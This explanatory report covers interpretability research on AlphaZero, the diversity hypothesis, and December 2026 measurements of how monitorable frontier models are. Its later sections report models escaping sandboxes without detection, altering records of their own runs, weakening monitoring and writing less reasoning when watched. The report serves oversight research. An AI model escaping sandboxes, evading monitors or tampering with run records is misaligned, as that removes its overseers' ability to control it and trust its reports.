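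In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's activations. They took positions from a database of human games and computed the value of many concepts for each position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Others came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose developers had written human ideas such as king safety and mobility into its scoring formula. The researchers then trained a sparse linear probe for each concept at each layer, and repeated this for copies of AlphaZero saved throughout its training.

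The probes predicted many of the concepts well. Most concepts were hard to read from the untrained network and became much easier to read early in training. The researchers also tested how well the concepts explained AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. The number and value of the pieces mattered first, and subtler ideas such as king safety and mobility became important later, which is similar to the order in which people usually learn chess.

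This is strong evidence that RL without human data can produce human concepts. But given the usual limits of probes, it doesn't show that AlphaZero had only human concepts, or that it used the ones the researchers found.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for what people didn't know, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores possible continuations. The researchers compared activations z⁺ from the continuation it preferred with activations z⁻ from worse ones, and looked for a direction v that used few entries and satisfied:

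v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ for every pair

Suppose activations have two entries. In one pair, the better continuation has activations (3, 1) and the worse has (1, 2). In another, the better has (2, 4) and the worse has (1, 4). The direction (1, 0) works because the better continuation scores higher along it in both pairs (3 > 1 and 2 > 1), while (0, 1) fails because the better continuation scores lower in the first pair (1 < 2). The first coordinate would then be a candidate for something AlphaZero selects for when it plans.

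Many directions found this way could be noise, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which handled the relevant positions poorly, on examples that strongly expressed the candidate concept. They kept the concept only if the earlier version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. To check for novelty, they kept only directions that they could reconstruct better from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games.

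Finally, they tested four top grandmasters. Each player solved chess puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions without any explanation in words, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

The study had only four players and no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles. Many of the ideas also seemed to combine familiar principles in unusual ways or prioritize them differently. Even so, the researchers extracted knowledge from a network's activations that experts apparently lacked, and experts seem to have learned some of it.

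This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. AlphaZero went beyond human knowledge, but people could learn some of what it discovered. However, the filter kept only concepts that another network could learn, and it discarded the great majority of candidates. The successful lessons therefore can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Some of the rejected candidates were probably meaningless, while others may have been real concepts that were hard to teach.

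Chess also makes this kind of work much easier. The researchers had a search procedure that identified better and worse continuations, and they could check a player's answer against AlphaZero's move. An auditor who found an unfamiliar direction in a language model would often have no comparable way to check their interpretation of it. The direction might concern how to schedule a computation or how to avoid a monitor.

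A language model starts with human concepts from pretraining, so it has less need than AlphaZero to invent its own. In the small mathematics runs, RL mostly strengthened features that already existed. New concepts are more likely to come from a long run on tasks that people do poorly, because human concepts help less in earning the reward there. Whether a new concept harms oversight depends on what it is about. A probe for deception could still work after a model develops a new idea about fluid dynamics, but a new way of dealing with graders might not fit any label that people had prepared.

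### Diverse training data and readable features

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. This hypothesis could be used to predict which RL runs will leave readable features.

The reasoning is that an agent trained on a few situations can rely on memorised details that happen to be useful there. It might learn to jump whenever a particular pattern appears in the background. Across thousands of situations that shortcut fails, and the agent does better if it represents the obstacle it has to jump over, which people can also recognise.

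The researchers tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so they could vary how many each agent trained on, from 100 to 100,000. They then judged how many of the features in each agent's network made sense. Agents that trained on more levels had more interpretable features and did better on new levels. The features were much harder to interpret in agents that trained on only 100 levels.

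These were small networks that processed images, and the measure depended on human judgement. More levels also made the agents more competent, so diversity may have helped only by forcing them to generalise. There seems to be no equivalent test on a language model. In Cammarata's later work on InceptionV1, changes to the architecture alone made neurons readable, which suggests that diversity can't be the whole explanation. But that work was on single neurons, so readable features may have been there all along, spread across many neurons.

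If the hypothesis holds for language models, RL on a narrow set of problems should produce less readable new features than RL across many kinds of task. Du and colleagues trained on narrow mathematics data, and the features that changed most were still easy to describe. But those features came from a model already trained on very diverse text, and the runs were short, so the result hardly tests the prediction. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model on 100, 1,000 and 100,000 different agent tasks, with equal compute, and having people label the features that changed without knowing which copy they came from.

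### The measurements of December 2026

After the May report, the institute began tracking some of these properties in its tests of frontier models. Taylor and colleagues published the results on 2 December 2026. They measured monitorability in a broad sense. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

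The largest change was in no-CoT capability. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. Astra's figure is higher than the institute's September estimate, but both are roughly seven to nine times the figures for earlier models.

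Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had difficulty doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of obeying such an instruction throughout any 1,000 words. If mistakes are independent, its chance of getting through 30,000 words without a slip is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. At 95% per 1,000 words, it is about 21%. A monitor is therefore more likely to catch a long plan than a short one, as long as it recognises the slip. The institute tested only explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

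In another test, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do. The monitor saw only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unidentified newer model, code-named Derwent, did so in 32%.

The 45% excludes the 64% of trials in which Mythos 5.2 refused. In 100 trials, it would attempt an escape 36 times and succeed without detection about 16 times. The institute also used a pre-release version with safeguards turned off. The result is best taken as a measure of what the model could do if it tried. Monitors caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

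These results matter for reasoning text because watching a model's actions is the obvious fallback when that text becomes less useful. In May the institute had described watching actions as a minimum level of oversight that was not enough by itself, and in December that minimum looked lower. A common argument that a model is safe has a similar weakness. The developer shows that the model can't do serious harm without written reasoning, then shows that a monitor would catch any harm the model plans in writing. As models become more capable without written reasoning, the first step gets harder to show, even if the monitor works just as well.

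Pre-release tests have also become less informative. In 96% of trials in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A developer who sees nothing concerning in a model's reasoning during such a test can't easily tell whether the model would also behave well outside it.

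According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. In those cases the agents' reasoning still revealed what they were doing, and the evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully manipulated that reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

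So far, events have moved in the direction the institute forecast in May, in some respects faster than it expected. This doesn't show that the individual probabilities were right, because they cover the period until AI research is automated, which hasn't happened yet. The cause is unclear from the December results, because the newer models differ from older ones in capability, architecture and training. The results also provide little evidence about representational drift or non-human concepts, since the reported tests measured what models did and wrote.

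### Earlier forecasts and how they did

*Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that the no-CoT time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a later paper by the same researchers, puts Astra's horizon most likely between 15 and 40 minutes, with a low estimate of 8 minutes. Even the low estimate would pass 7 minutes more than a year earlier than predicted. The most likely range includes 30 minutes, which the researchers hadn't expected for about another three years.

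The forecast had been a reasonable extension of the trend. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5.5 at about 3 minutes, with the horizon doubling roughly every year. Starting from 3 minutes in April 2026, that rate gives 7 minutes in mid-2027 and 30 minutes in the second half of 2029. For September 2026 it gives:

3 · 2^(5/12) ≈ 4 minutes

The most likely estimates for Astra are about 4 to 10 times that. A single model can be an outlier, but a developer whose safety argument relied on the trend would have lost years of expected margin within five months.

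Forecasts about interpretability have tended to be too optimistic. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This was a target with no probability attached, so missing it would not make Amodei a poor forecaster. The essay also didn't define "most" or "reliably", so people could disagree about whether Anthropic has met the goal.

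By any ordinary reading of the goal, Anthropic had not met it by early December 2026, and its interpretability team had narrowed its aims. The company's tools had found some real problems, but agents that used them in its auditing game usually missed the model's hidden motive. The game used one deliberately difficult model, so agents could find ordinary problems more often, but nobody has shown that they find most of them.

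If "by 2027" means the start of that year, Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal. If it means the end, the company has about 13 months left. To succeed, it would need tools that detect most of the problems models have without anyone planting them, with few enough false alarms that developers could act on the results.
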